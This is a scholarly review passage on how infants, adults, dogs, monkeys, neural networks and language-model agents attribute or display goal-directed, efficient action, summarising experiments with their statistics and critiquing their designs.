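*Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments, each with 24 ten-month-olds. In the first, which varied the size of the reward, infants watched an agent repeatedly choose, for example, a banana over a strawberry, and then choose between one banana and three. If they expected the agent to want more, they should have looked longer when it chose one banana. Instead, they looked longer when it chose three (19.3 seconds on average, against 15.0 for one). The Bayes factor was about 73 in favour of a difference, but a standard significance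 test fell just short (p = .058). Three bananas were also a new sight, so the infants may have been responding to that. Even so, they didn't expect the agent to take the larger amount, although ten-month-olds themselves crawl towards the container with more crackers in it.

The other two experiments kept the rewards equal. The agent first jumped over a low wall on one side to reach a banana, and over a high wall on the other side to reach another, with only one wall present at a time. Then both walls and both bananas appeared together. In the first version, infants looked for 29.9 seconds when the agent chose the high wall and 27.1 seconds when it chose the low one. The Bayes factor slightly favoured a difference (5.4), but the difference was not significant (p = .22), and only 14 of the 24 infants looked longer at the high jump. Schlingloff and colleagues suspected that the sound effects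 kept drawing infants' attention back to the screen, so they repeated the experiment in silence. This time infants looked longer at the low jump (25.5 seconds against 21.0), but the difference was again not significant (p = .29).

One explanation is that the infants thought the agent valued the banana behind the high wall more, because it had always made a greater effort to get it. Liu and colleagues had found that infants of the same age take greater effort as a sign of greater value. An infant who reasoned this way could make sense of either choice. Scott and Baillargeon's design makes this explanation less likely, because their actor had taken each pig when both were equally easy to get. This could be why the infants in their study formed a clear expectation, although those infants were also six months older.

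Schlingloff and colleagues also consider a more radical explanation, that infants this young don't compare goals at all. They may be good at comparing two routes to one banana, which they can do from the layout of the scene, but much worse at comparing two bananas that each have their own route.

*Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached* (2024) reports another attempt by some of the same researchers. They tested 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months and measured where the infants looked before the agent had chosen. A small blue agent stood near a wall with two doors, one closer than the other, and a red ball behind each. Both doors opened, the agent started to move, and the film froze for ten seconds. In the control trials, the doors opened the same way but there were no balls, so the agent had nothing to approach.

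The researchers' two preregistered analyses led to different conclusions. The first tested whether infants divided their looking evenly between the two locations. When there were balls, infants spent 60.6% of this looking time on the closer location, with strong evidence against an even split (Bayes factor 73.6). Without balls, they spent 53.5% on it, with weak evidence for an even split (Bayes factor 0.4). These results support the idea that infants expected the agent to choose the easier goal. The second analysis compared the two kinds of trial directly and found almost no evidence for or against a difference (Bayes factor 0.8).

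The direct comparison matters more, because the control trials were meant to measure how much infants look at something just because it is near the agent. If that tendency could account for most of the 60.6%, an expectation about effort has little left to explain. This worry is more serious because of an exploratory result: while the film was still moving, infants looked more at the closer location whether or not there were balls, with Bayes factors above 2,000 in both cases.

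Even a clear difference between the trials would have had another explanation, as the researchers acknowledge. Infants may have looked around the agent for something it could want and stopped at the first ball they found. A future experiment could rule this out by putting the nearest ball behind an obstacle, so that the further ball is easier to reach. The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, which only tentatively supports the idea that one-year-olds compare the effort two goals require.

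### Whether infants rank what an agent leaves behind

To conclude that someone prefers an apple to a pig, an infant has to notice that the person could have chosen the pig. Some evidence suggests that infants don't store this information in a form they can use. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) showed infants a hand that picked up other objects but consistently avoided one. When the hand finally reached for the object it had avoided, even 14-month-olds did not regain interest. In a version without a hand, the objects moved by themselves, and seven-month-olds did regain interest when one that had always stayed still began to move. So the infants probably could tell that an object's role had changed, but they didn't expect the hand to keep avoiding the same object.

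This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of the choice task, in which infants compare the two objects from the agent's point of view. Yet the second object must matter, because infants form no expectation without it or some other evidence of a goal. Perhaps it lets them see that the approach is selective but does not lead them to remember what the agent rejected. That would also fit the evidence that 9-month-olds need a second object to be present but do not rely on what it is.

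Mou, Province and Luo's 2014 study with three footballs is the best evidence that infants rank objects. But infants could pass that test just by remembering which balls the agent took, so the study is compatible with Feiman and colleagues' result.

Infants may rank an agent's preferences when the evidence allows it, but they don't need a ranking to attribute a goal. The actor with two identical pigs had no preference between them, and infants still worked out that she wanted a pig and would take the easier one. The infants who watched the red block go round its wall expected it to return to the same object, although they could not rank the new object. Infants may also tolerate some inconsistency in an agent's choices. The title of a 2019 paper by Duh and Wang states that infants detect patterns of choices "despite counter evidence", though the timing of the inconsistency matters.

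None of these studies gives much support to the idea that infants require an agent to have coherent preferences before they attribute a goal to it. A more direct test would show infants an agent that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and then swap the positions of one pair. If infants expected the agent to make the same choice from that pair, they would be attributing a goal to an agent whose preferences are circular. If they looked equally long at both choices, the circular preferences might have kept them from attributing a goal, or three pairs might have been too many to remember. To separate these explanations, a second group would need to see the same number of choices from an agent with transitive preferences.

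## Whether adults, other animals and neural networks attribute goals as infants do

Adults can say what they think an action is for, so researchers can compare the goals adults name with the movements they expect. Studies of other animals can test whether goal attribution requires language and a human upbringing. Researchers know exactly which examples a small neural network has learned from, which they never know with an infant.

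### Adults watching shapes and hands

Heider and Simmel's 1944 film shows two triangles and a circle moving about for two and a half minutes. Viewers described the shapes as living beings. Torabian and Grossman report that people who saw one triangle vibrate close to another took it for a fight. The film contains many cues at once, so it shows how readily adults see goals but not which cues make them do so.

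Later displays separated some of the cues. A short line that changes direction looks more alive if it also turns to point along its new path. Arrows that keep pointing at a target look like wolves chasing a sheep, even when they move at random. Random movement is not efficient, so the way a shape faces is apparently enough to give an adult an impression of intent. But an impression of intent is weaker than an expectation about what the arrows will do next.

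Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual teleology*, found that adults expect efficiency strongly enough to misjudge what they have just seen. Participants watched a hand start to reach across a touch screen for an object. The hand vanished partway, and they touched the place where they had last seen the tip of its index finger. The researchers filmed straight reaches with a clear path and arched reaches over an obstacle, then digitally added obstacles to the straight reaches and removed them from the arched ones, so that the same movements were efficient in one version and inefficient in the other.

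The table shows how far below its true position the 85 participants placed the fingertip, on average.

| | Clear path | Obstacle in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Straight reach | 17.7 pixels | 12.0 pixels |
| Arched reach | 19.7 pixels | 11.0 pixels |

People placed the finger too low in every condition, but the error depended on whether there was an obstacle. They placed the finger higher when the hand was about to hit something, as if it had begun to lift, and lower when the hand was arching over nothing, as if it had begun to straighten out. Both differences were highly significant, though small relative to a screen 1,050 pixels high. The bias appeared when participants had nothing else to do, and it was larger when they first had to say aloud whether there was an obstacle.

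To check whether the obstacle simply drew the eye upwards, Hudson and colleagues replaced the hand with a motionless shape, and the obstacle then made no difference. They also found the bias when participants, instead of pointing, judged whether a marker shown a quarter of a second later was in the right place. Flickering visual noise immediately after the hand vanished substantially reduced the bias, which suggests that the bias arises during or just after seeing rather than in later memory. Some researchers still attribute effects of this kind to people's decisions rather than to what they see.

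*Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory*, by McDonough, Hudson and Bach (2019), tested whether the bias depends on signs of intention. One group of adults saw the hand again. A second group saw a ball that bounced first, to make it look less self-propelled, and then followed the hand's path and changes in speed. A third group saw the ball travel in a straight line at a constant speed.

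The bias was clear for the hand and for the ball that moved like a hand. The difference between these two was not significant (p = .102), though the study could not show that they were equivalent. McDonough and colleagues found no reliable bias for the ball that moved at constant speed (p = .284), and the bias was significantly weaker for this ball than for the hand (p = .001). So the bias depends on what is moving, and probably more on how it moves than on whether it looks like part of a person.

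Besides lacking signs of intention, the ball at constant speed never curved, so viewers had little reason to expect it to rise over an obstacle or drop towards a target. This makes it hard to compare the adults with the 12-month-olds who expected an efficient path even from a circle that another circle had knocked into the air. Those infants had repeatedly seen the circle reach its target, whereas the adults' ball always vanished before reaching one, so the adults had much less evidence of a goal.

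### Movements that achieve nothing

A dancer ends up roughly where they began and moves no objects. If observers could only attribute goals that a movement reaches efficiently in the outside world, dancing would seem to have no goal. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) asked how adults interpret movements like this.

An animated character called Tim repeatedly jumped and then slid to one side and back, first left, then right, then left again. Twenty-six adults saw these movements put coloured balls into boxes of the same colours, and another 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. All 26 who saw the balls said that Tim meant to sort them. Of those who saw the empty space, 50 said that he intended to make the movements themselves, for instance to jump and then slide. Thirty-three gave him an external goal that they couldn't see, such as reaching for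 something overhead, and seven of them also named the movements. A few said he was dancing or exercising, and only two said he had no intention.

Participants then saw Tim's next move and said whether they had expected it. The last ball was yellow, and the yellow box was on the left, so Tim had to break his left-right pattern to sort it correctly. The table leaves out the seven people who named both kinds of goal.

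| What participants saw and inferred | Answers that fitted a continued left-right pattern |
|---|---|
| Balls and boxes; Tim was sorting | 2 of 26 |
| Empty space; the movements were the goal | 36 of 43 |
| Empty space; some external goal | 15 of 26 |

The last two groups had watched the same film, so we can learn something about people's predictions from the goal they named that we can't learn from the film alone. The goal they named may not have caused those predictions, because people who happened to notice the pattern would be more likely both to mention it and to expect it to continue.

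A second experiment showed that the movement had to look deliberate. When Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path, none of 30 participants said the movements were his intention. When he moved by himself, 14 of 30 did.

Schachner and Carey argue that observers should treat movements themselves as goals only as a last resort, because there are so many possible movements. Without this restriction, the finding could seem to make the efficiency principle empty, since every movement is a perfectly efficient way of making that very movement and an observer could always find a goal that fits. In an invented example, an observer starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that Tim wants to sort balls and a 10% chance that he wants to make some particular pattern of movements. If there are 1,000 equally likely patterns, each has a probability of only 0.01%. When sorting and one of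 these patterns predict Tim's movements equally well, sorting is still 100 times as probable. If there are no balls, sorting can't explain his movements, and the pattern becomes a serious candidate.

The idea also raises a problem for infant studies. In the usual detour and choice tasks, researchers count an infant who expects the same movement again as having failed to see a goal. But an infant who thought that jumping was the goal would also expect another jump. This could explain why 12-month-olds looked longer when a figure gave up its roundabout path for a better one. An earlier explanation was that they thought the figure could move in only one way, but they might equally have thought that moving that way was its goal. The adult results show that adults can reason like this, but they don't show whether infants do.

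None of these experiments tests whether adults stop attributing a goal to an agent when its other choices are inconsistent. A direct test could show adults a character with circular preferences, then ask what each reach was for and what the character will take next. The closest evidence is that almost everyone who watched Tim in an empty space attributed a goal to him, although he achieved nothing. If people are as reluctant to stop attributing goals to the inconsistent character, they will conclude that it has odd tastes rather than no goals. But Tim's movements were at least regular, and asking people about his intention invites them to name one.

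### Monkeys, apes and dogs

Macaques provide the closest parallel to the infant detour task. According to Hudson and colleagues, macaques, like human infants, show surprise when an agent doesn't try to avoid an obstacle or takes a needlessly long route to its goal. McDonough and colleagues support this with a 2008 paper by Rochat and others, *The Evolution of Social Cognition*. Its subtitle, "Goal Familiarity Shapes Monkeys' Action Understanding", indicates that the monkeys' response depended on what they already knew. That would be an important difference from infants, who attribute goals even to arm movements that nobody has ever made. Still, if monkeys expect efficiency at all, the expectation doesn't require language or human teaching.

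Animal studies provide more evidence on choice than on efficiency. In their January 2026 study of dogs, Gedai and colleagues cite findings that bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans treat human actions as goal-directed. Marmosets did the same for humans, other marmosets and a monkey-like robot, but not for inanimate objects.

Earlier results with dogs conflicted. In a study by Marshall-Pescini and others, dogs looked longer when a person switched to a new object than when the person took a new route to the old one. The dogs showed no such pattern for a black box that a hidden experimenter moved with a stick. Lonardo and others later showed dogs videos of people and of inanimate things, and found no sign that the dogs expected either to return to the same object. If anything, the dogs expected both to return to the same place, and many infants' eye movements suggest that they expect this too.

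In the 2026 study, each dog first watched one of four actors: a person walking around, a small robot interacting with a person, a robot that started from rest and changed speed, or a robot that was already moving when it appeared and kept a constant speed. The last robot was a control because its movement gave no sign of how it had started. The actor then approached one of two objects ten times, always the same one, before the experimenters swapped the objects' positions.

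Before the actor turned towards either object, the dogs looked longer at the one it had visited before, although that object was now in a different place (p < .001). In later trials, they again looked longer at that object when the actor went to the other one, but looked about equally at both when the actor went to its usual object. This makes it less likely that the dogs had just become interested in a frequently visited object, since they should then have favoured it wherever the actor went.

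The results were the same for all four actors, including the control robot. Gedai and colleagues had expected dogs to attribute goals only to actors that seemed alive. They point out that the control robot also started from rest and turned by itself once the demonstrations began, so the dogs may have come to see it as animate. The study therefore had no clearly inanimate actor, and it can't show that animacy mattered.

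The experiment is good evidence that dogs expect an actor to return to an object rather than a place, at least when they watch live, in the same room as the actor. But none of the actors had to go around an obstacle, so it also didn't test whether dogs expect efficient action, such as dropping a detour that has become unnecessary.

### A benchmark for infants and machines

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal connections. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned the infant experiments into a test for neural networks as well as infants. A simple shape, the agent, moves around a grid seen from above, among walls and other shapes. The observer sees eight short videos of the agent and then a test video with one of two endings. In most pairs of endings, as in the infant studies, the one that looks more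 familiar is the one that doesn't fit the agent's goal.

A network processes the eight videos and then predicts the test video step by step. The researchers use its largest prediction error as a measure of surprise, much as infant researchers use looking time. The network gets a pair right if its error is larger for the ending that ought to be more surprising, and guessing would score 50%. The benchmark has five tasks, but the table splits the efficiency task in two. The last column gives the range of scores for the three main networks in the 2021 paper.

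| Task | Before the test | Ending that should surprise more | Ending it is paired with | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Agent keeps going to one of two objects, in much the same place | Agent goes to the other object, now in the old place | Agent goes to the same object in its new place | 26–48% |
| Several agents | Agent keeps going to one object, in varied places | That agent goes to the other object | A new agent goes to the other object | 48–50% |
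| Blocked goal | Agent keeps going to one object, in varied places | Agent goes to the other object although it could reach its usual one | Agent goes to the other object because walls surround its usual one | 74–82% |
| Efficiency, one agent | Agent goes round a wall to an object | Agent repeats the old path after the wall has gone or moved | Agent takes an efficient path | 93–99% |
| Efficiency, two histories | Agent makes detours, either round a wall or round nothing | Agent that made necessary detours takes a wasteful path | Agent that made pointless detours takes a wasteful path | 50–74% |
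| Means to an end | Agent fetches a key, removes a barrier, then goes to an object | Agent goes for the key when it doesn't need it | Agent goes straight to the object, or fetches a key it does need | 67–80% |

Before the test, the networks learned from simpler scenes, drawn from a set of about 28,000 episodes. Some scenes showed an agent going around walls to reach a single object. Others showed an agent repeatedly choosing the same one of two objects right next to it. To pass the preference task, a network had to combine what it learned from both kinds of scene, because the preferred object in that task was some distance from the agent.

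None of the three networks did this. The two that processed each video as a sequence scored close to chance, and in about 70% of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The third scored far below chance because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. Yet all three were very good at predicting that the agent would take an efficient path.

A network can learn to predict short paths without tracking an agent's goal. The basic efficiency test has only one object, so a network could pass it by predicting the shortest route to that object, whatever the agent had done before. The comparison between agents with different histories requires the observer to use the earlier videos, and the two sequence-processing networks scored only 50% and 57% on it. In the 1995 jumping-circle experiment, infants' expectations depended on whether the earlier jumps had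 been necessary. A detour task without a control for whether earlier detours were necessary is therefore weak evidence of goal attribution, at least in a machine.

### Infants and networks on the same tasks

As of 2021, nobody had given the benchmark to infants. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) did so in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, testing infants over video calls while the parents kept their eyes closed. Their main experiment included 58 infants aged 11 months and six tasks, counting the tests of efficient and inefficient agents separately, with 47 to 49 infants on each task.

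| Task | Infants | Three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Looked longer when the agent changed objects (p = .049) | One favoured the old place; two had no clear expectation |
| Agent with an efficient history | Looked longer at the wasteful path (p = .008) | Same result, but stronger |
| Agent with an inefficient history | No reliable difference (p = .119) | No expectation of efficiency |
| Several agents | No reliable difference (p = .071) | No difference |
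| Blocked goal | No difference (p = .891) | Only the network that predicted whole video frames seemed to pass |
| Means to an end | No difference (p = .853) | Seemed to pass, but only when the barrier was completely absent |

A smaller first experiment also produced both positive results, which makes them more credible than the p-value of .049 alone would. They show that infants can apply both expectations to a new kind of scene, viewed from above, after eight short videos.

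Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect efficiency from an agent that has previously wasted effort, while networks do not. The evidence for this is weak, because the infants did not look reliably longer at that agent's wasteful path. Stojnić and colleagues rely on the lack of a significant difference between this response and the infants' response to the efficient agent (p = .484), but that doesn't show that the two responses are the same. The finding about networks is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, in which Gandhi and colleagues concluded that networks wrongly expected efficiency from agents that had behaved inefficiently.

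The researchers also measured how far each network's overall pattern of surprise was from the infants' pattern, and found distances between 0.30 and 0.49. The networks were clearly poor models of infants. But an imaginary observer that was always equally surprised by both endings had a distance of only 0.14, because the infants responded so evenly to the two endings on most of the tasks.

These networks are now mainly of historical interest. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, Hein and Diepold tried a different design, the video transformer. It matched the infants more closely than the earlier networks, but an analysis of its errors still revealed problems.

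### A model with planning built in

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) starts from inverse planning instead of learning everything from examples. In this model, each agent has some probability of choosing each object and some degree of efficiency, the β of the utility view. The model starts with rough estimates of both and revises them after each of the eight videos. An agent that keeps going to the blue object probably prefers it, and one that wanders probably has a low β.

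The model counts a test video as surprising if the agent has a different goal from the one predicted, is more or less efficient than predicted, or moves in a way the model can't explain. The model scored between 96% and 99.7% on the five tasks. It got 99.7% of the preference pairs right, whereas no network had reached 50% on them.

This shows that built-in assumptions about preference and planning are sufficient to solve the benchmark, but the comparison with the networks did not test those assumptions alone. The networks had to work from video images or from images paired with the agent's movements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the exact positions of everything in the scene, along with the rules that walls block movement, keys open locks, and a diagonal step costs √2 times as much as a straight one. Some of the model's advantage may have come from not having to identify objects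 and their positions from images.

The model also did much better than the infants. It passed the tests with several agents, blocked goals and keys, on which 11-month-olds showed no reliable expectations. Its results are therefore closer to what the benchmark's designers expected of infants than to what infants did. The benchmark also can't show whether observers need to assume coherent preferences, because no agent chooses among more than two objects.

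### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images and text, and can answer questions about pictures or videos. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) gave eight of them a version of Woodward's choice task. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. In half of the videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog moved to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum knocked something like a ball towards one of the two objects. The objects then swapped places, and the model chose between two pictures of what might happen next.

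The researchers scored a prediction as correct if it had an animate actor going to the same object or a ball going to the same place. They also tested 200 adults, each of whom saw one video. The models' behavior is easier to see if we convert their scores into how often each model predicted a return to the same object.

| | Animate actor | Object pushed by a pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% |
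| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% |

The first four models distinguished animate actors from pushed objects, and the other four did not. Qwen 3.5 Plus separated the two more sharply than the adults did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94% on pushed objects, but it also mostly predicted that animate actors would return to the old place. GPT-5.2 had the opposite bias and often predicted that a ball would follow its object.

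These results show that a system can learn to expect animate actors to choose consistently without anyone programming it to, but they don't show how the models arrived at their answers. The models could recognise a girl or a dog as something that has goals, so they did not have to work this out from movement, as infants do with a plain box. They may also have read descriptions of Woodward's experiment. The task had no obstacles, so it did not test whether the models expect efficient action.

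Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, used animations closer to Heider and Simmel's film. Two agents of different sizes and strengths moved among barriers and objects, and each had one of 36 possible goals, such as taking a circle to a certain corner or stopping the other agent from doing so. People identified the goals correctly 78% of the time. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2025, nor a smaller network trained on the same kind of animation reached human accuracy. The smaller network tended to mistake a tug-of-war over a circle for cooperation, presumably because both agents moved with the same object.

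Ying and colleagues also built an inverse-planning model that simulates the physics of the scene. It did about as well as people in three of the four types of scene. In the fourth, where the agents wanted to take the same object to different places, it identified only 59% of the goals, while people identified 76%. A version without physics did worse overall, which makes sense because efficiency depends on which actions are available, and a weak agent has fewer available than a strong one.

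### Whether efficiency has to be built in

The benchmark networks learned to predict efficient paths from examples, so this expectation doesn't have to be built in. But their training was unusually helpful, with thousands of episodes in the same kind of grid world as the test and only endings that fitted the agent's goal. Infants see people stretch, fidget, wander and change their minds. Still, they come to the laboratory after months of watching people and moving their own bodies, which may give them an advantage the networks lacked. Comparing an infant's eight videos with the networks' thousands of episodes therefore exaggerates how little experience infants need.

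The networks also failed to combine what they had learned about paths with what they had learned about choices. Eleven-month-olds showed expectations about both in the same kind of display. This difference could mean that infants start with a concept of a goal that connects the two, as the Bayesian model does, or that they learn such a concept from richer experience.

Treger and Ullman explored the second possibility with smaller networks, which predicted whether an actor would follow an object or return to a place. Some networks also received a label that marked each actor as animate or inanimate, but no information about what the label meant. With 320 training examples, these networks soon made perfect predictions, while networks without the label reached about 80% accuracy. In another experiment, a network first learned to distinguish animate from inanimate actors by whether they moved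 by themselves, and then used this distinction to predict their choices. Its predictions were almost perfect, while a network that had to learn everything at once reached only 60% accuracy with the smallest training set and 85% with the largest.

So a simple concept can make later learning much easier, even if the network has to learn that concept first. But the researchers helped the network a lot by choosing the concept and teaching it separately, whereas an infant would have to discover for herself that the distinction was worth making. The experiments also concerned choices rather than efficient paths.

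The machine results weaken the argument that an efficiency principle must be innate because nobody could learn it from examples, but they don't show that infants do learn it. The infants who responded to a needless reach at three and a half months had far less time to learn than those who took the benchmark at 11 months. A more informative experiment would be to train a network only on recordings of what infants see and do in their first three months, then show it a hand reaching over a barrier and take the barrier away.

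## How language-model agents fare by these criteria

The networks in the benchmark studies watched an agent and predicted its next move. A language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, can also be the agent. A program describes a scene to the model, carries out the move the model writes, and then describes the new scene. We can ask the questions about this agent that infants seem to ask about a moving box, including whether it takes the shortest path and whether it still arrives when the path changes.

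### Mazes written as text

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, on mazes. The model received each maze as a grid of symbols, with letters marking its own square and the goal. They instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it wrote one move at a time. The mazes ranged from open rooms to layouts with only one route between any two squares. They used ten mazes for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each one ten times.

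| Squares along each side | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on a shortest route | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on a shortest route | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

These figures measure efficiency. The agent never wasted a move in the open rooms, which are the closest counterpart to the end of a detour task. The drop to 66.6% looks worse than it is, because the score expected by chance also drops. In an open room, two of the four moves usually lie on a shortest route, so random moves would be right about half the time. In a maze with a single route, only one move is right, so random moves would score 25%.

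The agent also had to take very different paths to reach the goal in 300 different mazes, which is forced equifinality. It could still have relied partly on a habit, such as heading right and down. To check, Arghal and colleagues rotated each maze by 90 degrees, reflected it, flipped it across its diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the share of optimal moves (p = .838 for rotation, .784 for reflection, .602 for the diagonal flip and .179 for the swap) or how often the agent reached the goal. With 300 pairs of mazes and small effect sizes, a strong directional habit is unlikely, though this doesn't prove that the agent did equally well in the original and altered mazes.

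Free variation is much weaker evidence of a goal in a language-model agent than in a box. The program that runs a language model usually adds some randomness when it picks each word, so the agent may take different routes through the same maze for reasons unrelated to any goal. Its moves also became more varied as the number of walls increased, even though there were fewer good routes, so much of the extra variety was probably error.

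When Arghal and colleagues hid the parts of the maze the agent had not yet seen, it retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues therefore used only fully visible mazes, and the results above apply only to those.

### A key with no door

In the benchmark for infants and networks, fetching an unneeded key counts as surprising behaviour. Arghal and colleagues tested their agent with a key present, both with and without a locked door. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When there was no door, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17% of them. About 3% of its moves were wrong, and three quarters of those led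 towards the key.

In a third layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent unaffected by the key should take that route about half the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often with the key in the maze (71.4% of runs) than without it (75.5%).

The direction of the errors matters for goal attribution. We would expect scattered errors from an agent that has one goal but chooses noisily. Errors that mostly lead towards one object suggest that something else also influences the agent, such as a second goal or a learned association. However, a random wrong move would also lead towards the key fairly often, so the 75% figure is less striking than it sounds.

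Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may instead have created this association, since it described how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Repeating the test with a prompt that described the key as worthless would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Reading the agent's map

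When an agent takes a wrong turn, it may not be aiming for the goal, or it may be mistaken about where things are. Researchers can investigate which explanation applies to a language model by recording its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers what was in each square of the maze.

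The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, but was less precise about walls. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the probe's map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

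This is suggestive, but the probe's map explains the agent's moves no better than the real maze does. Averaged over the five sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the map and 86.9% in the maze. Most of the moves that were wrong on the map were right in the maze, so the agent must have been using information that the probe missed. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and goal raised the map's score above the maze's, but also made it easier for any move to count as right. A comparison with randomly blurred maps would be useful.

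The probes also gave evidence of planning. A probe predicted the model's first move 41.5% of the time from activations recorded just before the model started to reason about that move, and 66.5% of the time from activations recorded just after the reasoning. The earlier activations were better for predicting the first five moves together, although the probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

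A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by copying activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer always did, but that comes close to giving the model the other maze. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods which match internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. Arghal and colleagues' results fit that view, since the probes add detail to the behavioural evidence but couldn't replace it.

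### How much evidence a choice provides

A percentage of optimal moves is hard to compare across tasks, because some goals are easy to reach by accident. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that allows for this. It follows Dennett in tying goals to successful prediction, and compares the predictions of the utility view's noisy chooser, whose reliability is β, with those of pure chance. For an agent that makes one decision in each situation, the score is

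the highest value, over all β, of the average of ln P(a given s, goal, β) − ln(1/n).

Here, a is the action the agent takes in situation s, n is the number of actions available, and ln is the natural logarithm. P is the probability that a noisy chooser with the proposed goal would take that action. The score for several decisions is the sum of their individual scores.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting noisy chooser does the same, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. The average for chance is ln(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

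We can read the score as evidence for a goal. Ten choices by the 80% mouse are about seven times as probable if it is after the cheese as if it is choosing at random. For the perfect mouse, the factor is 1,024. A rough calculation for GPT-OSS-20B in the hardest mazes, which treats the three wrong moves as equally bad, gives 0.38 per move out of a possible 1.39. Ten typical moves would then be about 46 times as probable if the agent has the goal as if it is moving at random, even though a third of its moves were wrong.

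The formula also shows why the situation has to vary. A mouse that always went right would score 0, because it would go towards the cheese only half the time. If the cheese were always on the right, the same habit would score 0.69. But a thermostat would also score high for keeping a room warm, because the measure compares a goal only with chance, not with a simple mechanism.

A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent avoidance is not accidental, and they suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish avoidance from pursuit. They also point out that the result depends on which outcomes we consider. Any agent that acts predictably gets the highest score if performing exactly those actions can count as its goal. Measuring how well a language model pursues the goal of writing the text it writes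 would therefore tell us little. Schachner and Carey's dancing figure raised the same problem for the efficiency principle.

### Unable or unwilling

A clumsy agent that tries hard can get the same low score as a skilled one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. Their score is

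(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within the model's abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, suppose stacking two blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. A model that measures blocks well enough to average 17 centimetres, but actually averages 16.5, scores 0.75. If another model measures less well and could average only 16.5, it scores 1 for the same towers.

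Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. The four main tasks used three, four or five blocks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. Separate tests of each step, such as estimating the height of one block, showed what each model could do.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
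| Information gathering | Measure blocks with a noisy instrument, then build the tallest possible tower of two |
| Cognitive effort | Use given heights to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces each move and a 20% chance of an irrelevant passage of text |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, plan the two towers and build them |

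Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Measurements were typically off by 10% of a block's height, and models were told they could measure as often as they liked. Yet every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it only had to find the height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers anyway.

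The planning and building results are closer to a test of equifinality, because the model has to recover after a random action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored very highly. They made mistakes, but no more than their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4o scored lower because it was almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them.

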